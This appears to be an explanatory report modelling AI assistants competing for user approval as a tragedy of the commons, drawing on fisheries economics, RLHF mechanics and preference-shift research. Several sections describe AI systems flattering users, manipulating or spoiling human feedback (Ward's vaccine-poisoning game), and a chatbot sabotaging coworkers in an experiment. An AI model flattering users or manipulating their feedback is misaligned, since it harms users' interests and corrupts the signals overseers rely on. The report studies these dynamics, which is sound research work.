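# Tragedy-of-the-commons models of AI agents competing for human approval

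## The commons dilemma and how AI agents are rewarded

Tragedy-of-the-commons models of AI agents apply an old idea from economics, about herders who share a pasture, to AI systems that serve the same people and depend on their approval. Suppose a woman is thinking of leaving her job to open a café, and she asks three chat assistants from different companies about her plan. She has budgeted too little for rent. An assistant that points this out may annoy her a little, while one that tells her she is right gets a thumbs-up and perhaps her next question. Each company can make this small gain, but if all three assistants tell her she is right, she signs the lease without hearing about the problem with the rent.

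In these models, an agent is an AI system that acts on users and is rewarded, selected or paid according to how they respond. The provider is the company or person who trains and deploys it. An approval signal is any immediate response from users that feeds into training or selection, such as a rating, a choice between two answers, or continued use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" more narrowly, to mean only a language model that plans, acts and observes the outcome in a repeating loop. Competition for approval does not require that loop, so a plain chat assistant also counts as an agent here.

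### The pasture and the fishery

The idea is much older than its name. *The Banality of the Commons* (Banner, 2018) traces it back to Aristotle and through two centuries of English farming manuals. Walter Blith, a seventeenth-century writer on husbandry, valued one common pasture at three hundred pounds and an equivalent enclosed pasture next to it at nearly a thousand. He also noticed that people who overstocked the common did not profit overall, because rot among the sheep wiped out their gains every four or five years.

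William Forster Lloyd, a professor of political economy at Oxford, worked out the reasoning behind the commons dilemma in lectures that he published in 1833. He began with two people who agree to work together and split the proceeds. Each keeps half of what his extra effort earns and bears half of the loss if he slackens, so he has half the motive he would have alone. The motive shrinks as the number of partners grows, and in a multitude it has no force. Lloyd then described two partners with a common purse, each of whom spends a guinea from it as lightly as he would spend half a guinea of his own. Finally, he applied the reasoning to cattle. An animal that a farmer adds to his own field eats grass that his other animals would have had, while one that he adds to a common mostly eats grass that other people's cattle would have had.

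Lloyd's main subject was population. Thomas Malthus had argued that people have too many children because passion overcomes their judgement. Lloyd replied that even people who foresee the consequences would have too many, because most of the burden falls on others. His argument therefore does not depend on anyone being foolish or ill-intentioned. The fault, as Banner quotes him, may lie "with the constitution of the society" rather than with its members.

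H. Scott Gordon's *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) applies the problem to fishing. It attributes what people call overexploitation to the fact that the sea's resources yield no economic rent, the value left over once the fishers have covered their costs. An invented example shows how the rent disappears. Suppose that when E boats are out, each lands fish worth 12 − E, and that a boat costs 2 to run. With five boats, each lands fish worth 7, and the fishery's total profit is 25. If a sixth boat joins, each lands fish worth 6. The newcomer makes a profit of 4, but the other five lose 1 each, so the total profit falls to 24. Joining remains profitable until ten boats are out, each landing fish worth 2, which just covers its costs. The total catch is then worth 20, down from 35 with five boats, and the rent is zero.

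The loss of 5 that the sixth boat causes the others is an externality, a cost or benefit to other people that the decision-maker does not take into account. Economists credit the concept to Arthur Pigou's 1920 work, though Banner notes that Pigou apparently never used the word.

Karpoff (2021) points out in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* that even two fishers racing for the best spot can waste part of a fishery's value. The waste comes from the racing, so it can occur even if the fish don't run out. The problem arises because nobody can keep anybody else from fishing, which means that one fisher's restraint achieves little. Two US government biologists had seen this in Alaska's canneries, reporting in 1919 that whatever a canner spares for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans". Gordon's result of zero rent is an extreme case because it assumes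 that all fishers are alike. Karpoff cites later work in which some fishers are more efficient than others and part of the value survives.

The biologist Garrett Hardin named the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In his example, a herdsman considers adding one more animal to a pasture that is open to all. He would keep all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen would share the harm from overgrazing, so his loss would be only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

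Suppose an extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1 and does damage d, which n herders share equally. The owner's net gain is 1 − d/n, while the group's is 1 − d. Adding the animal therefore benefits the owner and harms the group whenever d is between 1 and n. In Hardin's own figures, d is exactly 1, the lower limit, so the group breaks even. The tragedy occurs only when the pasture is already so full that one more animal destroys more than it yields. It becomes easier to fall into as n grows, because the upper limit on d rises.

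Hardin saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, with people putting something harmful into the shared resource instead of taking something useful out. Each polluter's share of the damage is smaller than the cost of cleaning up his waste. Hardin thought this version of the problem was harder to solve because air and flowing water are difficult to fence.

### The dilemma in numbers

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, forest or groundwater basin, is hard to keep people from using, and what one person takes is no longer available to others. A public good, such as national defence or a radio signal, is also hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves no less for others. People typically overuse common-pool resources. They typically contribute too little to public goods because they can benefit without paying, which economists call free-riding. A herder who relies on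 his neighbours to limit their grazing while not limiting his own is acting in much the same way.

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, uses it to describe the problem with two herders who share a meadow. The meadow can feed a certain number of animals well for a season. Each herder grazes either half that number or as many as he thinks he can sell at a profit. In each cell, the first figure is herder A's profit and the second is herder B's.

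| | B keeps to half | B grazes all he can sell |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to half** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A grazes all he can sell** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps to half, A gets 11 by overgrazing and 10 by keeping to half. If B overgrazes, A gets 0 by overgrazing and −1 by keeping to half. A therefore does better by overgrazing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both overgraze and get 0.

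That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only his own choice. The outcome that gives each herder 10 is not an equilibrium, because either herder could get 11 by changing his choice. The game in the table is a prisoner's dilemma, which is one kind of social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each party does better for itself by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off when they all make it.

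A herder in the table gains only one unit of profit by not holding back when the neighbour does, but if neither holds back, their combined profit falls by twenty. A small gain can therefore drive a social dilemma. The result depends on the payoffs, though. If the 11 were a 9, a herder whose neighbour holds back would do best to hold back too, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium alongside mutual ruin. Calling something a commons does not establish which of these two games the parties are in; that requires finding out the payoffs.

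Ostrom, a political economist who won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources, also corrected Hardin on the facts. He had described open access, a pasture with no rules, but the users of many real commons have devised rules that have sustained the resource over long periods. At Alanya in Turkey, for example, about a hundred fishers draw lots for named fishing sites each September and then move along one site a day. Everyone gets a turn at the good spots, and anyone who fishes a site out of turn encounters the fisher whose turn it is.

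### How an agent comes to pursue approval

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists social dilemmas among the sources of conflict between AI agents and treats the pressures of training and selection as a separate risk factor. How those pressures could affect the woman with the café depends on what her three assistants are rewarded for.

A chat assistant can pursue approval without wanting it. It is built on a language model, a large network trained to predict text, and further training changes which answers it tends to give. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train the model further using people's judgements. It starts with a model that can already write fluent answers.

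First, the provider collects comparisons on many prompts. For each prompt, the model writes two answers, and a person, often a paid rater, marks the better one.

People cannot judge every answer that the model will ever write, so the provider next trains a second network, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts it until the numbers account for the raters' choices, usually by way of this formula:

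P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%.

The last stage is the policy update ("policy" is the technical name for the model being trained). The model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without a check on this process, the model can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. The provider therefore penalises distance from the starting model, and the training objective becomes the average reward minus β times a measure of that distance. A small β makes the penalty weak, so the model can move further from its starting point to get a higher score.

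This last stage can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters pick the warmer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. Under the formula above, that is a score gap of about 0.41. If training fully optimizes its objective, it multiplies the odds of the warmer answer by e^(0.41/β), which is roughly 58 when β is 0.1. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the warmer one about 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and β varies between providers, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size.

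The rater records which answer seemed better on reading it. The data don't show whether the café could pay its rent a year later, unless the rater thought to check the figures. This allows sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or the user's interests support. Researchers have since measured sycophancy in trained models.

Some rewards don't depend on human approval. Reid and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends on an outcome that a program can check. This suits software, where errors surface quickly, and they contrast software with law, where checking an answer takes a qualified practitioner. Advice about a café is more like law than software. Approval probably matters most in conversations of that kind, where there is no test for the agent to pass or fail.

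Providers can apply the same method to live users as well as hired raters. A provider can put a thumbs-up button under each answer, show two answers and ask which is better, or record whether the user carried on and came back the next day. It can then fit a reward model to this data, or release two versions of an agent to different groups of users and keep the one that does better on these measures. A hired rater judges an answer to a stranger's question, while a live user, such as the woman with the café, may be judging an answer about her own plan, which she already hopes is good.

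Market competition also favors assistants that users like, without any training step. People try several products, keep the one they like and cancel the rest. The provider that keeps them earns the revenue and learns from their conversations, and its rivals may copy whatever seems to have worked. If users left the assistants that contradicted them, the flattering ones would gain market share even if none of the three companies had ever trained on ratings.

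Hardin's herdsman decides to add a cow, but with AI agents it is harder to say who decides. A provider chooses which signals to train on and how much weight each gets, but its agent can flatter without the provider having chosen flattery or even noticed it. Lloyd's point about fault applies here with some force. A provider that wants its agent to mention the rent has to arrange for that, for instance by giving ratings less weight or by paying for raters who check the figures, and it gives up whatever approval the candid answers lose.

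## In what sense human preferences are a shared resource

When all three assistants praise the café plan, the woman may lose her savings, but this is a commons dilemma only if the assistants' providers lose something too. The resource they deplete might be the information in her feedback, meaning how much a provider can learn about what she wants from her ratings and choices. It might be the quality of her preferences, meaning how closely what she wants matches her reflective benefit, which is what she would judge, after time, information and thought, to have been good for her. Or it might be her trust, meaning her willingness to act on what an assistant tells her.

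One of these can get worse while another stays intact. If she gives a thumbs-up because praise is pleasant, but still cares most about having a café that survives, her preferences are sound but her feedback is misleading. If months of praise have taught her to want praise more than accuracy, her feedback may accurately record preferences that have got worse. If she finds out about the flattery, she may stop believing assistants even though she wants the same things as before.

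Fisheries economists call the current amount of a resource the stock. A common-pool resource such as a fishery is hard to fence off and subtractable, meaning that using it leaves less. A fishery's stock also regenerates, so catching fewer fish today leaves more for later. Feedback, preferences and trust meet these conditions to different degrees.

### The information in feedback

Reading feedback does not use it up, since two providers could study the same thousand ratings and each learn as much as it would have learned alone. Influencing the person who gives the ratings does deplete the resource, so the closer parallel is with Hardin's polluters, who put something harmful into a shared resource. A provider can keep ratings on its own servers, out of its rivals' reach, but it can't easily keep rivals away from the rater, who brings to each assistant whatever habits she has picked up from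 the others.

Ward's *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes how one AI system could gain by spoiling the feedback that another learns from. In the game it uses, a human and an AI agent share a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Only the human knows the rule, so the agent has to infer it from what the human does.

Ward's example has two human-agent pairs during a pandemic. The humans want two types of vaccine in different proportions. Each human states a preference, every player sees both statements, and the agents then make the vaccines. One agent can poison the other pair's human so that she gives no feedback. Her agent then does not learn what she wants and may make vaccines that better suit the poisoner's pair.

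Ward says an agent has an influence incentive over something if that thing would have turned out differently had the agent not played its best strategy, however well the other players responded. An influence incentive over another player's action is a manipulation incentive if it leaves that player worse off, and a cooperation incentive if it leaves them better off. The definition includes influence that is only a side effect of the agent's strategy. This matters for flattery because an assistant can spoil a user's feedback for its rivals without planning to.

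Ward also proves that manipulation can prevent an observer from learning anything about a person's reward function from her behaviour. The theorem assumes that the manipulator can make any person behave in any way, and that it is indifferent to who behaves in which way because every assignment brings it the same reward. A request for the first vaccine might then come from someone who wants it or from someone who wants the second, and the manipulator's interests don't make either more likely.

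If the manipulator does favour some assignments, perhaps because some people are easier to push in a particular direction, an observer who knows the assignment can work backwards from it. A manipulator with only partial control also destroys less information. Suppose a rating correctly reveals, 90% of the time, which of two answers a user prefers, and agents then turn half of all ratings into coin flips. If nobody can tell which half, accuracy drops to 70%. Ward points out that an observer who can't rule out manipulation loses information even if none takes place. A provider that only suspects that half the ratings were manipulated has to discount them all by the same amount.

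The theorem's second condition, indifference, does not fit a flatterer, which wants a thumbs-up from everyone. But if everyone gave it one, the ratings would still be useless, for the simpler reason that they would all be the same.

As a remedy, Ward proposes that agents assume all humans have similar reward functions, an assumption he calls the shared value prior. An agent with this prior can learn about what its own human wants from the other human's statement about vaccines, and poisoning her would destroy that information. An agent manipulates someone when it values changing her action more than seeing what she would have done otherwise, and the shared value prior raises the value of seeing it.

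One reader commented on the post that this was a temporary solution at best, because the agent will eventually learn all it can about its own human's wishes and then have nothing to lose by manipulating the other human. Ward had listed this drawback himself and replied that agents might stay uncertain for longer if people's preferences changed over time. He had also conceded that people's values may not be similar, and that influence may be worth more than information even if they are. An agent that strongly values information might interrogate people to get it. Ward was not sure that he endorsed the prior, but he thought it was the right type of solution.

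The comments also criticise the definition of manipulation. A message to a large group nearly always leaves somebody worse off, so the definition seems to condemn almost all communication with groups.

Another reader asked what would happen with many humans, since an agent might learn what it needed from some of them and then poison the rest. Ward agreed and added that many potential manipulators would face a social dilemma, because if any one of them manipulates the target, none of them can benefit from observing her.

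This remark comes close to describing human feedback as a commons, but it is a single sentence in a reply and gives no payoffs. Suppose that one manipulator is enough to ruin the feedback for every agent, whereas one extra cow takes only a little from a pasture. Suppose also that unspoiled feedback is worth v to each agent and that manipulating is worth b to an agent that does it alone. Once one agent manipulates, holding back protects nothing, so the others may as well manipulate too. If all the others hold back, an agent that manipulates gains b and loses v. When b is smaller than v, it does better to hold back, and restraint can last as long as the agents expect it of each other. When b is larger than v, the agent manipulates anyway, which is a tragedy only if the agents' efforts then cancel out and leave each with less than v.

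Feedback probably regenerates faster than preferences or trust, because a provider can hire raters who have never used its rivals' products or ask the same person again later.

### The quality of preferences

If one of three assistants teaches a user to expect praise, the other two will find it harder to please her with candour. The quality of her preferences would then be subtractable, since one assistant can reduce it for the others. Access to it is also hard to restrict, because any assistant she talks to can affect it. Experiments on users are needed to test whether flattery changes what people want.

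Regeneration is less straightforward. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, call for mathematical models in which a system and its users change each other. Their introductory example is about attention, which can stand in for preferences here. A recommender system, software that picks which videos or posts to show, serves a single viewer. At each step, half of the viewer's attention span fades and the quality of the latest video adds to what is left:

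next attention = 0.5 × current attention + video quality

Watch time is attention multiplied by quality. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality drops to 0.5 and stays there, watch time immediately halves to 1, then falls to 0.5 as attention declines. When quality returns to 1, each step closes half of the remaining gap in attention. Good videos restore this viewer's attention, which would fade to nothing if she were left alone, whereas a pasture recovers when the cattle leave. If three platforms shared her and her attention depended on the average quality of their videos, two-thirds of the benefit from one platform's improvement would go to its rivals.

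The one-half in the formula is an assumption chosen for illustration. Finding out whether real preferences are deteriorating would require measuring preference shifts, which are changes in what a person wants caused by interaction with an agent. This is difficult because people's preferences also change on their own. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing how preferences change under a recommender with an estimate of how they would have changed without it.

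One method uses records of what a system showed its users and what they chose to train a model that predicts how users' preferences would develop under a different recommender before anyone deploys it. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method has to assume a rule that links what people want to what they click.

The comparison then needs a baseline. The simplest is users' initial preferences, but this treats every change as suspect. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences people would develop if they could see everything on offer and choose freely among it. As a practical substitute, they use the preferences people would develop if a recommender showed them random items, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

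To measure the distance from a baseline, they value the items a user chose under the recommender twice, once by her preferences at the time and once by the baseline preferences. If a video is worth 8 to her by her current preferences but would have been worth 3 by her baseline ones, it adds 5 to the distance. A recommender that shows people things they would have liked anyway scores close to zero.

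Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They gave the recommenders an incentive to manipulate users by making users with certain preferences more predictable, and so easier to engage. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised engagement over the whole interaction. A third also looked ahead, but its training gave equal weight to engagement as judged by users' current, initial and natural preferences, which penalised it for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences. The table shows the value to users of the items they chose, measured by each of the three sets of preferences.

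| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender did best on the measure that companies usually track, but the choices it led users to make were worth about nothing by the preferences they had started with. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company might find it large if its rivals did not accept the same loss. A herder who limits his own grazing faces the same problem.

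Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on predicted users instead of the simulated "real" ones. The penalised version still scored much higher when judged by the real users' preferences, with a total of 15.52 across the three measures against 3.36 without the penalty. These results show that the method can work when its assumptions roughly hold, but not how often actual recommenders shift preferences, because the experiment was designed to reward shifting them.

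An agent's effect on a person's preferences is also harder to measure when several agents serve that person. Carroll and colleagues ask what would happen without one recommender. If three assistants flatter the woman and one disappears, the other two go on flattering her, and her preferences may develop much as before. Each assistant's measured effect could then be small even if their combined effect were large. Measuring the decline of a shared stock would require comparing her with someone who used none of them, or who used three candid ones.

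### Which changes count as damage

Measuring how far preferences have moved from a baseline does not show whether they have got worse. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate permissible changes from manipulation by looking at two further kinds of preference. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences come about. For example, someone may be glad to acquire a taste through practice but object to acquiring it through subliminal messages.

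In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) find the random baseline inadequate. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. A recommender that gradually got him to like them would move him away from his initial preferences, and probably from his natural ones, but he would welcome the change. They argue that only knowledge of his meta-preferences can distinguish this from manipulation. They suggest a system could warn users how an item might change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about content.

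Meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, which makes them a better reference point, but an agent can influence them too. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change what users want to want and then satisfy them legitimately. They leave open how easy that would be.

Reflective benefit has a similar problem. Many fields define a person's true interests as what she would want with full information and enough time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that this definition already favours reflection, while some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. Judging preferences by reflective benefit therefore involves a choice of values, although the choice is easy in the café example, where the woman would presumably want to have known about the rent.

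Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and doubt that there is a fixed set of preferences to protect. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and a person's sense of identity to lasting values. Drawing on research in psychology and economics, they argue that people form these preferences partly by acting, using tools and answering questions about what they want. An AI system that people use heavily will therefore help shape their preferences, whether or not its designers intend it to.

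Kanwal and Tran therefore propose limits on how a system may change people. A system should keep a person's layers of preference from pulling against each other, and it should preserve her options when it is unsure what she wants. Three other limits bear more directly on flattery:

- Under bounded influence, designers compare a person's expected preferences with those she would develop under a baseline system. They cap both the total difference and the difference at any one time. For a teaching system, the baseline might be a human tutor.
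- Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end of a period, does not wish that things had gone differently.
- Epistemic integrity requires that the system does not make factual errors worse when those errors shape what people want.

An assistant that makes the woman more confident in her rent figures would break the epistemic rule. The endorsement test is easier to cheat, because an agent that has reshaped someone's values may also have reshaped her final judgement. The cap on influence would help, but Kanwal and Tran leave its size and the baseline open. They say deciding which changes are improvements requires value judgements beyond the framework. For instance, a baseline of no intervention would protect an existing addiction.

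Extreme caution does not solve this either. Kanwal and Tran discuss a criterion from Carroll's later work that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences a person might come to hold. Doing nothing always meets this criterion, and in realistic cases it would often be the only option that did.

### Trust in assistants

Trust fits the definition of a common-pool resource fairly well. A new assistant benefits from people's good experiences with older ones, and nobody can easily prevent this. It is harder to establish whether one assistant's misconduct uses up trust in the others.

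Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested something close to this in two preregistered experiments with about 700 participants each. Participants read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted colleagues' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software that it needed. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act morally and immorally, and how much moral concern it deserved, and rated a wider group in the same way.

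In the first experiment, a chatbot assistant's bad act lowered people's opinion of chatbot assistants in general about as much as a human assistant's bad act lowered their opinion of human assistants in general. In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, and people judged all AIs or all humans. The AI's misconduct still lowered their opinion of all AIs, but the human's misconduct did not significantly affect their opinion of all humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may see AIs as more alike than they see humans.

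They also describe 13 earlier experiments on competence by Longoni and colleagues, in which over 3,000 participants read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure lowered participants' evaluations of other AIs more than a human's failure lowered evaluations of other humans.

This evidence supports subtractability only indirectly. Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements and expected these to lower trust. The assistant in their experiments committed sabotage, which is more blatant than agreeing with a weak business plan. They did not follow participants over time, so the experiments don't measure how fast trust recovers.

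Flattery also differs from sabotage in that users may never notice it. The woman may trust assistants more after they praise her plan, and lose that trust only if the café fails and she connects the failure with their advice. The stock of trust can therefore rise while the assistants are doing damage. More trust isn't always better, since someone who relies on flatterers would be better off trusting them less.

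### Where the comparison with a pasture fails

Unlike a pasture, users have interests of their own, so agents could manage them profitably while serving them badly. Overgrazing is bad because it hurts the herders and the people who depend on them, so a rule that maximised the herders' long-run profit would solve their problem. If all AI providers agreed to keep people's preferences stable, predictable and easy to satisfy, they might stop depleting the feedback they rely on, but their users could still be worse off than under competition that sometimes upset them. Users can also respond in ways that a pasture can't, as the woman could by asking an accountant, comparing the three answers or cancelling her subscriptions.

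Preferences also have no agreed carrying capacity. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses a standard fisheries model, in which a population grows slowly when it is very small and when it is close to its carrying capacity, the largest number its environment can support. Growth is fastest at half that number, so a stock of that size allows the largest sustainable catch. Regulators can argue about the figures for cod, but they know what they are estimating. Nobody has proposed a unit for the quality of preferences or a level of influence from which they recover. The cap on influence in *Constructive Alignment* would serve a similar purpose, but it has no numerical value yet.

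Restraint is also harder to define. A herder who keeps his cow at home takes nothing from the pasture, but an assistant that warns the woman about the rent can still change what she wants, since she may decide that she no longer wants a café on that street. It may change her preferences more than the flatterer does. Restraint here has to allow for such changes. It means giving up some immediate approval to serve users without making their feedback, preferences or trust less reliable as guides to what benefits them.

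### How others have applied the idea to AI

The comparison between AI agents and herders dates to at least 1993, when Turner argued that artificial agents sharing a limited resource could reproduce the commons problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* credits him with making the link explicit and studies AI agents that draw too much energy from a shared supply.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simple mathematical model of the problem. Each agent raises a measure of its own success without seeing what the others do. The real goal improves as the total of these measures rises, but collapses once the total passes a threshold. With ten agents and a threshold of 100, each can safely raise its measure to 10. If one goes to 11 while the others stay at 10, the goal collapses even though that agent's own measure has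 gone up. Manheim's example is overfishing across several regions, where each fleet sees only its local fish. He also mentions false reviews that corrupt rating systems, which is close to the problem of spoiled feedback, but he treats them as an attack by an opponent rather than overuse of a shared resource.

More recent work covers several resources. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), four agents request shares of 100 units of computing capacity. In *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, Noroozian et al. (2025) argue that AI developers who take from freely shared online knowledge without giving anything back are like the users of an exhausted commons. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel (2026) discusses a model in which AI erodes humanity's shared knowledge.

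The shared resource in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) is professional expertise, which is closer to preferences because it is a human capacity. Firms rely on experts to check what AI produces, but they are cutting the junior jobs in which people become experts. Fishers can see their catches shrink, whereas a decline in expertise shows up only in employment patterns over a generation. A decline in the quality of preferences could be even harder to notice, because approval ratings might rise throughout.

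None of these works treats preferences as the resource that runs out. Research on preference change, meanwhile, leaves out competition between agents. Franklin and colleagues call preference change an externality of changing people's behaviour, but they do not model several agents competing for the same person. Carroll and colleagues simulate one recommender at a time. Ward's reply about many manipulators combines the two subjects, but only for the information in feedback.

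## When winning approval pays each agent and harms them all

If we treat preferences or trust as a stock, we can calculate how far competing agents would deplete it. The model below is an illustration made for this report. It follows the structure of standard fishery models, and nobody has fitted it to data on real users.

The stock, R, is 1 when users' preferences or trust are in full health and 0 when they are ruined. Left alone, it grows back at a rate set by g. Agents wear it down when they win approval exploitatively, for example by flattery. If H is the total effort that all the agents put into this, and q measures the damage per unit of effort, then

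change in R = gR(1 − R) − qRH

The stock stops changing when regrowth equals damage, which happens at R = 1 − qH/g. If H reaches g/q, the stock falls to zero.

Agent i puts in effort h_i and earns approval of h_i × R, on the assumption that flattery wins more from users who still trust what they hear. One more unit of effort earns the agent R, but it also lowers the stock by q/g, which costs the agent h_i × q/g. The agent does best where these are equal, at R = qh_i/g. If N identical agents all do this, each one's effort lowers the stock by an amount equal to R. So R = 1 − NR, which gives

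R = 1/(N + 1)

Each agent's effort is then 1/(N + 1) of the amount that would destroy the stock. Together the agents earn (g/q) × N/(N + 1)². If they acted as one, they could earn at most g/(4q), with half the stock left. Their joint payoff is therefore 4N/(N + 1)² times that maximum.

| Number of agents | Stock that remains | Joint payoff, as a share of the maximum | Each agent's payoff, as a share of what a single agent would earn |
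|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 89% | 44% |
| 4 | 1/5 | 64% | 16% |
| 9 | 1/10 | 36% | 4% |

Even without rivals, an agent pursuing its own long-run interests halves the stock, because its interests differ from those of users, who would prefer no exploitation and a stock of 1. Nine agents reduce the stock by 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a single agent. Only the additional 0.4 is a tragedy of the commons, which is a separate harm from exploitation by a single agent. Merging the nine providers into one would undo the 0.4 reduction but leave the other 0.5.

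The assumption that flattery earns less approval as the stock falls is more plausible when the stock is the user's trust than when it is her preferences. A user who has come to want praise may reward flattery more than she used to. The agents would then all lose only if something else suffered, such as the information in her feedback.

*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) presents a closely related model, in which several populations share a resource. One population is responsible, and its rules reward people for consuming less when the resource runs low. The other M populations are greedy. Their members always consume heavily, and each population's leader decides how heavily. The leader's payoff is the extraction rate multiplied by the level at which the resource settles, which has the same form as h_i × R. In one special case, each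 leader extracts 1/(M + 1) of the most that the resource can bear, as each agent does in the illustration.

As more greedy populations join, each leader's payoff shrinks towards zero, but some of the resource can survive. It does so if a person in the responsible population still does better by holding back than by overconsuming when the resource is nearly gone and most people there are holding back. Vahmian and Paarporn's formula, with the figures in their examples, gives a resource level of about 28% of full abundance when that advantage is 0.8, and about 9% when it is 0.2. If holding back leaves that person worse off, the resource dwindles to nothing as greedy populations are added. For AI assistants, the responsible population might correspond to a group of candid assistants that restore what the flatterers deplete.

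These results assume that the leaders can see how much the others extract, whereas the agents in Manheim's model could not. The game also has equilibria in which the resource is lost, because no single leader can save it by taking less if the others take more than it can sustain.

### A test for a single flattering act

The steady-state model compares levels of effort over the long run. A simpler test applies to a single act. Suppose that flattering a user gains an agent b in approval now and costs all agents together L in approval later. An agent that handles a share s of the user's interactions bears sL of that cost. It gains by flattering if sL is less than b, and the agents lose as a group if b is less than L. The dilemma exists when both are true:

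sL < b < L

If b = 1 and L = 5, an agent with a tenth of the user's interactions gains 1 by flattering her and loses 0.5. If ten such agents each flatter her once, each gains 1 but bears a tenth of the damage from all ten acts, or 5, so each ends up 4 worse off than if they had all been candid. Hardin's herdsmen face the same arithmetic, with L/b as the damage that one animal does and 1/s as the number of herdsmen.

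If L is smaller than b, flattery raises the agents' total approval even after the damage, although the user may have reason to regret it. If sL is larger than b, self-interest is enough to keep an agent candid. For example, with L = 5, three assistants that share the woman's questions equally would each lose 1.67 by flattering her, so each would do better to mention the rent. With L = 2, each would lose only 0.67, so all three would praise the café.

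### What the dilemma depends on

With b = 1 and L = 5, an agent has a reason to flatter only if its share is below 20%. Agents with equal shares would therefore flatter if there were six of them but not if there were four. The relevant share is the provider's, because the provider decides how to train its agents and bears the loss on all of them. If one provider has 60% of a user's interactions and four others have 10% each, the large provider loses 3 by flattering and each small one loses 0.5. The large provider has a reason to hold back while its rivals flatter. If it loses users to them as a result, its share falls and its reason to hold back weakens.

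Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, found a threshold of this kind in a simulation. Each software agent learned by trial and error to gather apples from six patches and was rewarded only for its own apples. Apples grew back faster in fuller patches, and an empty patch never recovered. The researchers gradually added more agents. With two to four agents, all five training runs kept good results. With five to seven, the agents quickly ate everything and all ended up worse off. Willis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fact that the harm an agent does to itself by overharvesting shrinks as more agents join. The collapse was more abrupt than the formula 1/(N + 1) would suggest, probably because patches can be permanently emptied.

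Willis and colleagues also measure how severe a dilemma is by imagining that each agent keeps a fixed fraction of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest fraction an agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In the one-act test with n equal agents, this level is L/(nb), provided that is less than 1. With b = 1 and L = 5, ten agents could each keep half of their reward, while twenty could each keep only a quarter.

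Market share can be a misleading guide to s, the provider's share of the affected user's later interactions. If a provider has 5% of the market but its customers use nothing else, its s is 1 for each of them, and it bears all the damage it does, however many rivals it has. A commons arises only when users consult several agents or move between them.

When users do switch between agents, part of b may come at a rival's expense. If flattery wins a conversation that another agent would otherwise have had, the agents as a group gain nothing from it. Any lasting damage then leaves them worse off, even if L is smaller than b.

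The test also assumes that damage spreads to all the agents in proportion to their use, but in practice some of it may stay with the agent that caused it. If a fraction f spreads and the rest falls on that agent, its loss is (1 − f)L + fsL. For an agent with a tenth of the interactions and L = 5, the loss is 2.75 when half the damage spreads, well above the gain of 1. That agent has a net gain from flattery only if at least 89% of the damage spreads.

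This condition is hard to meet, and changed preferences probably meet it more often than lost trust does, since a user who catches one assistant flattering them may blame that assistant most. The experiments by Manoli and colleagues do not show how much of the total damage from one AI's misconduct falls on other AIs.

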